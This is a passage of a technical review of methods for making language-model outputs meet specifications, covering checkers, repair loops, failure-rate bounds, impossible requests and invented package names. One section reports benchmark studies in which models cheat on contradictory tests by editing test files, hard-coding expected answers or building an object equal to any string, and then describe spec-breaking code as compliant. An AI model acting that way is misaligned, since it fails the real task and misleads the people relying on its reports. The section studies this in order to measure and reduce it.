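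Specifications also change after training ends. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) notes that a Terraform script must match the schema of the current provider version. Jana and colleagues built and tested TerraFormer with Terraform 1.12.0. They say their pipeline can accommodate later versions with updated checkers, but the model would still need more training to learn the changes. With retrieval, an engineer only has to replace the manual. In the tests by Nekrasov and colleagues, retrieval also gave GPT-4o a relative gain similar to TerraFormer's.

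Further training, like retrieval, makes faults less likely but does not rule them out. A quarter of TerraFormer's scripts on IaC-Eval failed even validation. Pimparkhede and colleagues tested Ansible models that had already been fine-tuned, yet few of the outputs matched the schema without a mask.

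## Can checking and repair close the gap?

Since trained models still produce faulty outputs, engineers usually put a checker after the model. When the checker rejects an output, the system can generate a new one or have the model revise it.

### Drawing again or revising

Discarding and redrawing is rejection sampling. Each attempt starts from the same prompt, so on a given request every attempt has the same chance of being right. In a repair loop, each attempt depends on the one before:

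1. The model writes an output $y_1$ for the request $x$.
2. The checker tests it. If it passes, the loop returns it.
3. If it fails, the loop adds the output and the error message $e_1$ to the prompt, and the model draws a revision from $p(y_2 \mid x, y_1, e_1)$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until an output passes or the loop reaches its limit and reports failure.

Repair suits a long output with one local fault, because the model can keep the rest. If the approach was wrong from the start, generating a new output is more likely to avoid it than repairing the old one.

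A revision can also break something that worked before. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system for industrial controllers, built by the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. To guard against such breakage, the system discards all earlier verdicts after every edit and runs every check again. It also compares each pass the model reports with the log of tool results, and treats a pass without a matching entry as unchecked. Each check can trigger at most two repairs, and editing the code does not reset the count. If some checks still fail after that, the system marks the task as incomplete.

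### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose a model gets 60% of its outputs right, and the checker accepts all of those plus 30% of the wrong ones. Of 100 outputs, the checker accepts 60 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 83% of accepted outputs are right. Since the checker accepts 72% of attempts, rejection sampling needs an average of about 1.4 attempts per accepted output.

In general, if the model is right with probability $p$, and the checker passes a share $a$ of right outputs and a share $b$ of wrong ones, then

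$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts increase the chance that some output passes, but making an accepted output more likely to be right requires a better checker or a better model.

| Case | Accepted outputs that are right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 83% | 1.4 |
| Checker passes only 10% of wrong outputs | 94% | 1.6 |
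| Model is right 80% of the time | 93% | 1.2 |
| Checker also rejects a fifth of right outputs | 80% | 1.7 |

The calculation assumes that all requests are equally hard. If they aren't, retrying can lower the share of accepted outputs that are right. Suppose the model is always right on half the requests and right 20% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 60%, and 83% of the first attempts that pass are still right. With unlimited retries, though, every hard request eventually gets an accepted output, and only 45% of those are right. Out of 100 requests, retrying raises the number with a right output from 60 to 73 and the number with an accepted wrong output from 12 to 27. A retry limit turns some of those wrong outputs into reported failures.

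A repair loop may also raise $b$, because the model writes each revision to satisfy the checker and might do so without fixing the real fault.

### Five candidates for each controller program

Chen and colleagues, who built the CycleBench tests for controller programs, combined both approaches in a system called CycleGen. The model first writes a small set of tests from the requirement, each with inputs for successive scans and the expected outputs. It then writes five programs in a separate conversation that does not include the tests. A program that fails to compile gets one repair attempt. CycleGen runs the tests on every program that compiles and returns the one with the best score, even if it fails some of them.

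The table averages results over eight models. A program counted as behaving correctly if it passed the benchmark's hidden scan-by-scan comparison. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Method | Compiled | Behaved correctly | Share of compiled programs that were correct | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 84.93% | 74.63% | 87.9% | 1,929 |
| Five programs, first that compiles | 92.23% | 79.94% | 86.7% | 9,740 |
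| The same, with compiler repair | 94.85% | 81.69% | 86.1% | 11,922 |
| CycleGen: repair and self-written tests | 94.89% | 83.31% | 87.8% | 18,197 |

The largest gain came from rejection sampling with a compiler as the checker, which returns the first of five programs that compiles. The share of compiled programs that were correct fell slightly, as expected when some tasks are harder than others. Compiler repair lowered that share a little more, and the self-written tests returned it to about its original level.

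CycleGen produced many more correct programs, but the gap between the share of programs that compiled and the share that behaved correctly grew from 10.3 to 11.6 percentage points. CycleGen also used more than nine times as many tokens as a single request.

Generating more than five programs did not help. With eight, CycleGen used 38.8% more tokens and returned four fewer correct programs out of 2,408. In 86.4% of cases, at least one of the five programs behaved correctly, so perfect selection would have added only about three percentage points. In most of CycleGen's failures, none of the five programs was correct. Chen and colleagues developed and tested CycleGen on the same benchmark, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

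### What an error message leaves out

An error message helps only if the model can fix the fault. Zhou and colleagues compared four remedies on five of the harder languages in DSL-Bench: SysML v2, Verilog-A, UFL, behaviour trees and Terraform.

| Remedy | Average gain in task pass rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Repair with feedback alone | 3.83 |
| Repair with feedback and retrieved documentation | 7.37 |
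| Retrieval before writing, no repair | 8.02 |
| Retrieval before writing, then repair with both | 16.29 |

Feedback alone helped least. Zhou and colleagues explain that it corrects local errors without supplying concepts the model lacks. The full combination gained more than the sum of the separate gains from retrieval and feedback-only repair. It raised the syntax pass rate even more, by 34.34 points, so it also produced many more outputs that the tools accept but that fail the task.

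The feedback in these tests came from the same evaluator that graded the final outputs. An engineer can expect similar gains only with an equally good check for the task, and few new requests have one.

In *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025) also found retrieval more useful than plain repair for Terraform. GPT-5 scored 35.83 on IaC-Eval when it could revise its scripts using plain-language error messages, and 54.90 with retrieval. Their own system, MACOG, divides the work among several model-driven agents, masks tokens that break the grammar or the provider's schema, and turns each validator error into a small, specific edit. They report that it scored 74.02, and 56.93 without the trial deployment that tests each script. However, the caption of their main results table calls the MACOG scores "placeholder values",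 so these two figures are not reliable evidence.

Sometimes an error message points to the wrong place. *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that build neural networks, which pass arrays of numbers from layer to layer. In one example, a layer receives 401,408 numbers but expects 25,088. The program crashes on the line that uses the layer, but the wrong number is in an earlier line that defines the layer.

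DeepGroundRepair records the shape of every tensor as the program runs and traces a shape mismatch back to the layer that caused it. It then blanks out the suspicious settings and uses a language model to fill them in, with the recorded shapes written beside the code. When two branches of a network must produce matching shapes, the language model generates several combinations of settings, and a solver rejects those that would leave a mismatch.

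The tests covered 100 tasks and six open-weight models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The table compares DeepGroundRepair with the better of two methods that gave the model the ordinary error message and one chance to revise.

| Library | Programs that ran: ordinary message | Programs that ran: DeepGroundRepair |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| PyTorch | 31.3% | 41.2% |
| PaddlePaddle | 19.5% | 31.5% |

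A program that runs can still build the wrong network. Ma and colleagues compared each program's line count before and after repair to check whether its meaning had changed. The count stayed the same in about 94% to 96% of cases, but altering one number can change the network without changing the count.

### Running controllers and measuring parts

A compiler can't check whether a program behaves as required, so some systems run the program and report the result to the model. One such system, SemaPLC, was tested on a refinery controller that must set a value to 500 when the flow is low and 2,500 when a sensor fails. An early version of the program compiled but used 2,500 for both. SemaPLC simulated low flow and returned the incorrect result to the model, which then corrected the program.

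Tu and colleagues introduced each kind of check one at a time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to measure its effect. The 65 tasks required code that fits into an existing project. The behaviour score is the average share of output signals that match a reference program's throughout a test, and a program that doesn't run scores zero.

| Checks in the loop | Compiled | Behaviour score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
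| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Model reviews the code against a checklist | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Compiler added | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Test runs added | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

Test runs barely changed the compile rate but raised the behaviour score by 10.4 points. More programs ran, which also revealed more wrong values. The share of outputs that were missing or never ran fell from 74.7% to 21.5%, while the share with a recorded wrong value rose from 2.1% to 24.4%.

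SemaPLC averaged 52.2 on these tasks across seven models, compared with 31.4 for the best of three earlier systems. On 117 stand-alone programs, 72.6% passed a formal check, compared with 63.9%, though a program could pass with up to 20% of its required properties unproved.

Chen and colleagues had much less success when they ran SemaPLC on CycleBench with GPT-4o. Only 45.85% of programs behaved correctly, compared with 72.76% when they asked GPT-4o for the program directly. They had to adapt the software and limited it to 12 model calls per task, so the result may be weak evidence of how SemaPLC performs in its intended setting.

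A strict checker can reject many correct programs. SemaPLC accepted 75 programs, of which 69 (92%) were correct, but it also rejected 42 correct programs and left 27 more without a complete, current verdict. Allowing a second repair after each failed check fixed three programs and broke three others.

A CAD program can measure a mechanical part that a script has built. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) uses two nested loops. The inner loop returns crash messages to the model, up to three times. Once the script runs, the outer loop measures the part's overall dimensions, volume and number of faces, and checks that its surface is closed. A second model, Claude Opus, compares these measurements and three rendered views with the request. If it finds a fault, Claude Sonnet revises the script, up to five times.

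On 100 parts, 95% of the scripts from a single request to Sonnet ran, compared with 100% from the full system. The median overlap with the intended part rose from 0.81 to 0.96. The mean Chamfer distance fell from 28.37 to 0.74, but the median barely moved, so most of that improvement came from a few parts that the single request got badly wrong. Repair accounts for only some of the gain, because the full system also plans the part and retrieves documentation, and 88 of the 100 parts passed the outer loop's first inspection.

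The images mattered most for complex parts. Without them, the mean Chamfer distance for these parts rose from 1.42 to 49.68, because a badly shaped part can still have plausible dimensions and volume.

The judge eventually accepted all 100 parts, including two that scored below 0.6 on a surface-matching measure where 1 is perfect. It also accepted a drone frame with small gaps between the arms and the hub. Barkley and colleagues consider the frame unsuitable for manufacturing, although its overlap with the reference was 0.985.

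### Tests that repeat the model's mistake

If a model misreads a request, it may write tests that contain the same misreading. In Lahiri's example of removing duplicates from a list, a model that wrongly drops every repeated number could write a test that expects that result, and the program would pass. CycleGen keeps the tests and the programs in separate conversations, which stops the model from fitting one to the other, but the same model still writes both from its reading of the same requirement. Tu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in SemaPLC.

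In the calculation above, suppose half of the wrong outputs come from misreadings that the tests share. Those outputs all pass, while the other half still pass 30% of the time. The checker then accepts 65% of wrong outputs, and the share of accepted outputs that are right falls from 83% to 70%.

Chen and colleagues examined the quality of self-written tests on 24 tasks. Of 138 test suites that ran reliably on the correct reference program, only 75 accepted it. The other 63 each contained at least one wrong expectation. They also made small changes to the reference programs, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Suites that had accepted the original program caught the change in 99 of 135 trials and missed it in the other 36 (27%).

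Such tests are too unreliable to decide on their own whether a program is correct. CycleGen uses them only to rank five programs, so a test with a wrong expected result does less harm when it lowers all five scores equally. Compared with returning the first program that compiled, choosing by test score turned 49 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures.

Barkley and colleagues try to avoid the problem by having a stronger model judge the script than the one that writes it. This should help with mistakes peculiar to the first model, but both models come from the same company and may share other mistakes.

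Cassidy, Garreau and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating hallucinations and omissions in LLMs for invertible problems*, describe a method developed at IBM that keeps the original request from the checking model. A human designer writes a table that lists a circuit's outputs for each combination of inputs, and one model turns the table into Verilog. A second model is given only the Verilog and the column headings, and must rebuild the table. If the two tables differ, the cause could be an error in the Verilog, an error in the rebuilt table, or a gap in the designer's original.

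The test used a router that passes data between the cores of a chip. The router has 13 units, 11 of which contain logic and went through the check. Seven models each wrote about 1,500 to 2,000 lines of Verilog, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rebuilt the tables. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 13 units right at the first attempt.

The comparison caught three errors that simulation had missed. It also raised some false alarms, including four where the tables differed but described the same behaviour. In five other cases, the tables matched but the circuit failed in simulation, because the designer's table was incomplete.

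A match can also hide two errors that cancel out. The first model might leave out a rule, and the second might put it back because such circuits usually have it. Cassidy and colleagues therefore still recommend formal verification. The method also needs a specification as detailed as the code, since no model could rebuild the exact wording of a one-line request from a finished program.

### Putting a limit on the failure rate

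When no checker is perfect, an engineer can still try to show that failures are rare. Mohandas's chance-constrained inference sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the probability that an accepted output breaks a requirement:

$$P(\text{output breaks a requirement} \mid \text{accepted}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The simplest way to test such a limit is to examine a fixed number of accepted outputs. If the true failure rate were above $\varepsilon$, the chance of finding no failures among $n$ independent outputs would be less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. An engineer who finds none can therefore claim the limit with 95% confidence if $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05$, which gives

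$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

A limit of 5% takes 59 outputs without a failure, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

The claim holds only if the outputs are independent, so near-copies of one program don't count as separate evidence. The outputs must also come from the same model, settings and mix of requests as those in real use. A new release of the model or the library requires collecting the evidence again.

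The engineer also needs a separate, reliable test for failures, because the outputs have all passed the checker already. If this test misses 30% of failures, finding none in 299 outputs supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.4% instead of 1%.

Even a valid limit applies to the average over requests, so a controller system could meet it overall while failing often on long programs, which had the highest failure rate in CycleBench.

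## What do models do when no conforming output exists?

Some requests have no correct output, although checking, repair and limits on the failure rate all assume that one exists. A user may ask for an i7 laptop with a standard battery, a combination the product rules forbid, or for code that uses a package nobody has published. In the earlier notation, for such a request $x$, every possible output $y$ has $H_k(x,y) = 1$ for at least one requirement $k$.

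These unsatisfiable requests also help researchers separate hallucinations from ordinary errors. Either one could cause a model to fail a test on a task that can be done. But any attempted solution to an impossible task relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true. The right answer is to tell the user that the request can't be met.

### 270 impossible programming requests

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 requests by hand across six programming languages, each with a note explaining what is wrong with it. They fall into three families:

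- theoretical impossibilities, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory
- plausible things that don't exist, such as a Rust package called `serde_ultra`
- a mixed group of misspelled package names, libraries requested in the wrong language, altered textbook problems and open tasks

Some requests in the mixed group can be met, for example by correcting the spelling, so the benchmark contains fewer than 270 strictly impossible requests. Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 solvable controls that differ only minimally from an impossible request, for instance by naming a real package, so a model that refuses everything would fail them.

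Claude Opus 4.6 read each response together with the note and labelled it a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. A response that contained a warning but still included the code counted as a hallucination. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses.

Seventeen open-weight models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, responded to every request once. They hallucinated on 54% of the 270 requests, refused 31%, and gave a sound answer to the other 15%. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 control responses.

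| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that don't exist | Mixed group | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 34% | 77% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 10% | 51% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 13% | 40% |

The larger models were much better than the smaller ones at recognizing theoretical impossibilities, but had less of an advantage at noticing that a name doesn't exist. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about arbitrary facts. The limits of computation come up often in textbooks, but no pattern separates a published package name from a plausible unpublished one.

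Size may not be the whole cause. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. The models up to 32B also ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. Within one family, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B had the same overall rate of 46%.

The choice of request explained 34% of the variance in the outcome, and the choice of model explained 15%. Models treated a misspelled package name as real 14% of the time, but they did so 94% of the time for the correctly spelled name of a fictional package for npm, the JavaScript registry. Attackers can register such names. Wording may also matter. Models hallucinated 64% of the time when a request was phrased as internal documentation work and 43% of the time when it was phrased as coming from someone learning the language, though each request appeared in only one wording.

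In about two thirds of the hallucinations, the model gave no warning. In another 19%, it warned the user before writing the code, and in 13% it solved a different task without saying so. These shares are rough, because the judge and the human labeller agreed on only 67% of cases.

A compiler or package installer would catch 47% of the hallucinations, but another 43% would run because the code uses only real functions. In those, the false part is a comment, name or explanation that describes the code as doing something it can't. Even for the nonexistent packages and features, 18% of hallucinations were of this kind, since a model can write ordinary code and attach the fictional name to it.

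MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, but on 28 of the 361 requests it used its whole budget of 16,384 tokens on reasoning and never answered. With eight times the budget, 23 of these 28 runs finished. Dasu and colleagues suggest treating an exhausted budget as a sign that the task may be impossible. This sign is weak, because the budget ran out on 14% of the theoretical impossibilities and 9% of the solvable controls.

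The absolute rates depend on this set of requests, and some of the notes could go out of date, for example if someone publishes a package called `serde_ultra`. The study also includes no closed models, so it doesn't measure how often the strongest current systems invent a missing package.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) evaluates closed models on a different kind of impossible task, in which passing the tests requires violating the written specification. It alters the tests of 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and about 350 tasks from SWE-bench. The "one-off" tasks change one expected result, so that a test might require $f(2) = 5$ where the specification implies 4. The "conflicting" tasks keep the original test and add the contradictory one beside it.

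No program can both pass these tests and follow the specification. The models could read and edit the test files, but the instructions in the prompt were to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized a test's exact input and returned the expected result. In one task, a value had to equal two different strings at once, so GPT-5 created a type of object that compares as equal to any string.

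On the conflicting contest problems, replacing a loose prompt with a strict one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved normal performance and stopped models from editing them, but models still wrote code to fit faulty tests. Letting a model resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

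Another change let models submit a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The SWE-bench rates could be biased in either direction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the alterations had broken the test files in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones, for example by leaving code that doesn't compile. A model that repairs a broken file and then passes would count as cheating, which could raise the rates, but a model that leaves the file alone can't pass, which could lower them.

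In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) repeated the idea with newer models and 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The researchers told the model to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts under varying amounts of pressure.

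| Model | Attempts that cheated (of 120) | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model recognized the conflict in its written reasoning, so these attempts, unlike invented packages, did not come from a missing fact. Most of the programs contained nothing invented. The hallucinations were in the reports to the user, where in 22% of the cheating attempts the model described code that broke the specification as if it followed it.

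Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it and to leave that test failing. The instruction also stated that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts, and they reported the conflict in 279 of them. Because the instruction both set a priority and permitted an incomplete result, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

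### Conflicting requirements in driving and reactor design

Engineering requirements can also conflict without anyone noticing. Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, gives the example of a self-driving car travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts its sensor range to 30 metres. The model must choose the car's speed $v$ after five seconds, subject to two rules:

- The car must be able to stop within the distance it can see, so $\frac{(v/3.6)^2}{2\mu g} < 30$. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.4, this allows at most 55 km/h.
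- It must not brake harder than 2 m/s², or the car behind may hit it, so $\frac{120 - v}{5 \times 3.6} \le 2$. This requires at least 84 km/h.

No speed meets both rules, but GPT-4o proposed one in all 30 runs. When the prompt included a hint to check for a paradox, the model reported the conflict in 27 of 30 runs.

Error messages alone didn't help a weaker model. Zhang ran GPT-4o-mini through a five-round repair loop 20 times, and it never settled on a speed. It typically proposed 55 km/h, got an error for breaking the braking rule, switched to 84, got an error for breaking the visibility rule, and switched back.

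The second task concerns a chemical reactor with seven constraints, three of which can't all be met at once. If $k$ is the reaction rate and $\tau$ is the time the chemicals spend in the reactor, converting 95% of the input requires $k\tau \ge 3.0$. Keeping impurities below 2% requires $0.35\,k^2\tau \le 0.02$. Dividing the second condition by the first gives $k \le 0.019$ per second, so $\tau$ must be at least 157 seconds, but the third constraint limits it to 120 seconds. Any two of the three can be met together, which makes the conflict harder to spot.

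Zhang's framework, CAAF, splits a problem into small tasks and gives each to a separate model call. A program tests the results against written rules. A reviewing model then reads the failures and either requests a correction or declares that the rules conflict. Corrections must not change values that have already passed. The table shows how often each setup detected the reactor conflict in 20 runs.

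| Set-up | Conflict reported |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a hint | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini told to apply the rules itself and retry | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the checking program | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 with reasoning and the checking program | 20 |
| CAAF with GPT-4o-mini | 20 |

Haiku alternated between two violations until it ran out of rounds, while Opus used the same program to identify the three conflicting constraints. A checker can show that one proposal fails, but CAAF relies on a language model to infer that every proposal will.

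CAAF also reported the driving conflict in all 30 runs. It then let the engineer choose between handing control to the driver, accepting harder braking, and fitting better sensors. If the engineer chose harder braking, CAAF changed the braking rule to 3.6 m/s² and set the speed to 55 km/h.

These results don't show how often CAAF would declare a conflict where none exists. Zhang ran a solvable version of the driving task, with visibility raised to 90 metres, and CAAF succeeded in all 20 runs. But the first proposal was valid every time, so the reviewing model never had to distinguish an invalid proposal from an impossible task. Zhang reports no results for a solvable version of the reactor task.

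### Giving up on problems that have solutions

On harder problems, models sometimes wrongly conclude that no solution exists. *MathConstraint* (2026) gave models 329 combinatorial problems, and the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 66.9% without tools. In some failures, a model didn't find a solution and wrongly concluded that there was none. In others, a model declared a problem solvable but submitted an invalid solution.

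*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models scored well on unsolvable problems by returning an empty answer to nearly everything. GPT-5.2 mostly avoided this on small problems, which it could solve, but it declared larger problems unsolvable based on how hard they looked. A high refusal rate on unsolvable problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize them unless it is also tested on solvable ones.

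Training can improve a model's judgement of whether a problem is solvable. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) trained a model to recognize unsolvable problems and tested it on two kinds of problem, using cases outside the range of its training data. The model was right about 88% of the time on each kind. It correctly classified 94.4% and 99.8% of the solvable cases, but only 81.6% and 75.6% of the unsolvable ones.

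### What the remedies do with an impossible request

A mask that allows only finished answers hides the conflict. For example, if a schema requires a speed, the model has to write a number. MARIN's mask allows only functions that exist in the project, so a model asked to call a missing function would call a different one instead. That output looks more trustworthy than one with an invented name, because every name in it is real.

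Retrieval that always returns the closest entries has a similar weakness, since the closest match to a fictional package is a real package for a different purpose. An exact lookup is better evidence, because if the registry is complete and the name is missing, the package doesn't exist.

Repair loops depend on the checker. When no output can be right, the earlier formula with $p = 0$ shows that every accepted output is wrong. If the checker passes a share $b$ of wrong outputs, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts gets through is

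$$1-(1-b)^n.$$

With $b = 0.3$, five attempts return a wrong output 83% of the time. A perfect checker would reject all five, but the loop could report only that it had found nothing, which also happens when a task is possible but difficult.

A solver can do better if it receives the whole request. Previti and colleagues tested both versions of their solver-guided decoder on 35 prompts that conflicted with the specification. To write each prompt, they computed a smallest set of choices that no valid output contains, such as an i7 with a standard battery, and asked for exactly those choices. The forward-only version always returned a valid configuration that ignored part of the prompt. The backtracking version reported a conflict in 33 cases. In the other two, the language model failed to detect that the remaining values contradicted the prompt.

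The backtracking version's report that no conforming output exists is not a proof, because the model may have wrongly rejected some values. Previti and colleagues don't say how often this happens with prompts that could be met.

If the user's demands are also written as formulas, the solver can prove the conflict without relying on the model's judgement. But if a model writes the formulas, it can make mistakes. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on 77 problems, 14 of them impossible. The model invented solutions to three of the impossible problems when it answered directly, but none when it reasoned step by step or translated the problem for a logic solver. Step-by-step reasoning was more accurate across all 77 problems, however, with the model correctly judging whether a solution existed 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.4% to 89.6% when using the solver.

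### An output format that allows the model to decline

A model constrained by a mask can decline only if the format allows it to. The schema therefore needs two alternatives, a normal result and a report that the request can't be met. A status field with a different fixed value in each distinguishes them, so the engine doesn't need to enforce the "exactly one" rule that caused problems earlier. The report must not require the fields of a normal result, because the model would then have to invent values for them.

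The report should also identify what makes the request impossible. For the laptop, it could be `{"status": "impossible", "conflict": ["processor = i7", "battery = standard"]}`. A solver can confirm that these two choices never occur together, just as a registry lookup can confirm that a package is missing. Without such details, a program can't tell a justified refusal from a model giving up. For the same reason, "no solution exists" and "no solution found" need separate status values. If the model runs out of tokens, the status should be "no solution found".

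The order of the fields may matter. Dasu and colleagues suggest asking whether a task is feasible before asking for the code, because many models state the problem and then continue anyway. But putting a status field first would force the model to decide before it has reasoned about the task, so a reasoning field should probably precede it.

Giving a model the option to report a conflict doesn't ensure that the model uses it, as Claude Opus 4.1 showed in *ImpossibleBench*. The instructions also need to make clear which requirement takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. Developers who train or select models have to give credit for correct refusals, which software tests usually score as failures.

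## How do invented names become a security problem?

When a program calls a function that doesn't exist, it crashes and the programmer finds out. An invented package name can do more damage because someone else can register it. Python and JavaScript programmers get most of their packages from two public registries, PyPI and npm. Anyone with an email address can publish there under almost any unclaimed name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. While a name is unclaimed, the command to install it fails. Once a stranger claims it, the same command installs whatever code they uploaded, and that code can run during installation.

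The model's output is the same whether or not someone has registered the invented name, but once the name is registered, no error message exposes the mistake. Security researchers call deliberately registering such names "slopsquatting". It resembles typosquatting, the older practice of registering misspellings of popular names, but it exploits models' errors instead of people's typing errors.

### The first large measurement

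In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. To find out which packages each sample needed, they searched it for install commands and asked the model twice, once showing it the code and once the original task. They then looked up every name in lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

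Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were not on the lists, and these included 205,474 different names. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three GPT models and 21.7% for the open-source ones. Install commands appeared in only 7% of outputs, so most of the names probably came from answers to the follow-up questions. The 19.7% therefore mainly measures how models answer a user who asks which packages to install.

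The models often repeated the names they invented. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A recurring name is a greater risk because more users will receive it. However, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two character changes of a real package's name, and 48.6% were at least six changes away. Typosquatting defences that look for slight misspellings would therefore miss most of them.

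Spracklen and colleagues also tested three remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval of package descriptions | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-refinement | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning on valid answers | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

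In self-refinement, the model labels each package it named as valid or invalid, and generates a new answer if it labels any invalid. This barely helped CodeLlama, which labelled most names as valid, including invented ones.

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. The share of HumanEval tasks solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3% for DeepSeek Coder and from 19.6% to 16.4% for CodeLlama. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a later method that may avoid this decline. The method searches for prompts that produce invented names, then trains the model against those names while leaving neighbouring tokens alone. The paper reports 88% fewer invented packages with no loss on coding benchmarks.

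### Newer models and a corrected count

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The first versions of the paper reported that 4.62% to 6.10% of package mentions were invented. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and lowered the range to 3.63% to 5.02%. The earlier counts had relied on outdated package lists and had counted correct import statements as invented when a package's import name differed from its install name.

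| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

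The best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's, so the lowest rate did not improve in two years. But the open-weight DeepSeek model now performs about as well as the commercial ones. None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026, and they answered without retrieval, so a current coding agent that searches the registry could do much better. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which could make the measured rates too low.

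All five models invented the same 104 names. Someone who registered just one of them could reach users of several companies' models, though the registries' rules bar outsiders from registering some of the names.

Churilov also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) were registered within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. If the registered names were typical of invented names, only about one response in several thousand would name a package that a stranger had since registered. However, an attacker would prefer names that recur often.

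The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names attracts registrations because a list of names that all the models had invented was public by mistake for six months. One of the 104 names was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The main comparison was too small to detect a rise in the registration rate from about 1% to anything below 10.5%, so it doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe.

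### What counts as an invented package

How a study counts invented names can change these rates considerably. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that modules such as `os` come with Python and so don't appear on PyPI. Counting them as invented would have raised the average Python rate of their eight small models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov found no such cases among the names in question, so the size of this error depends on how a study extracts its names.

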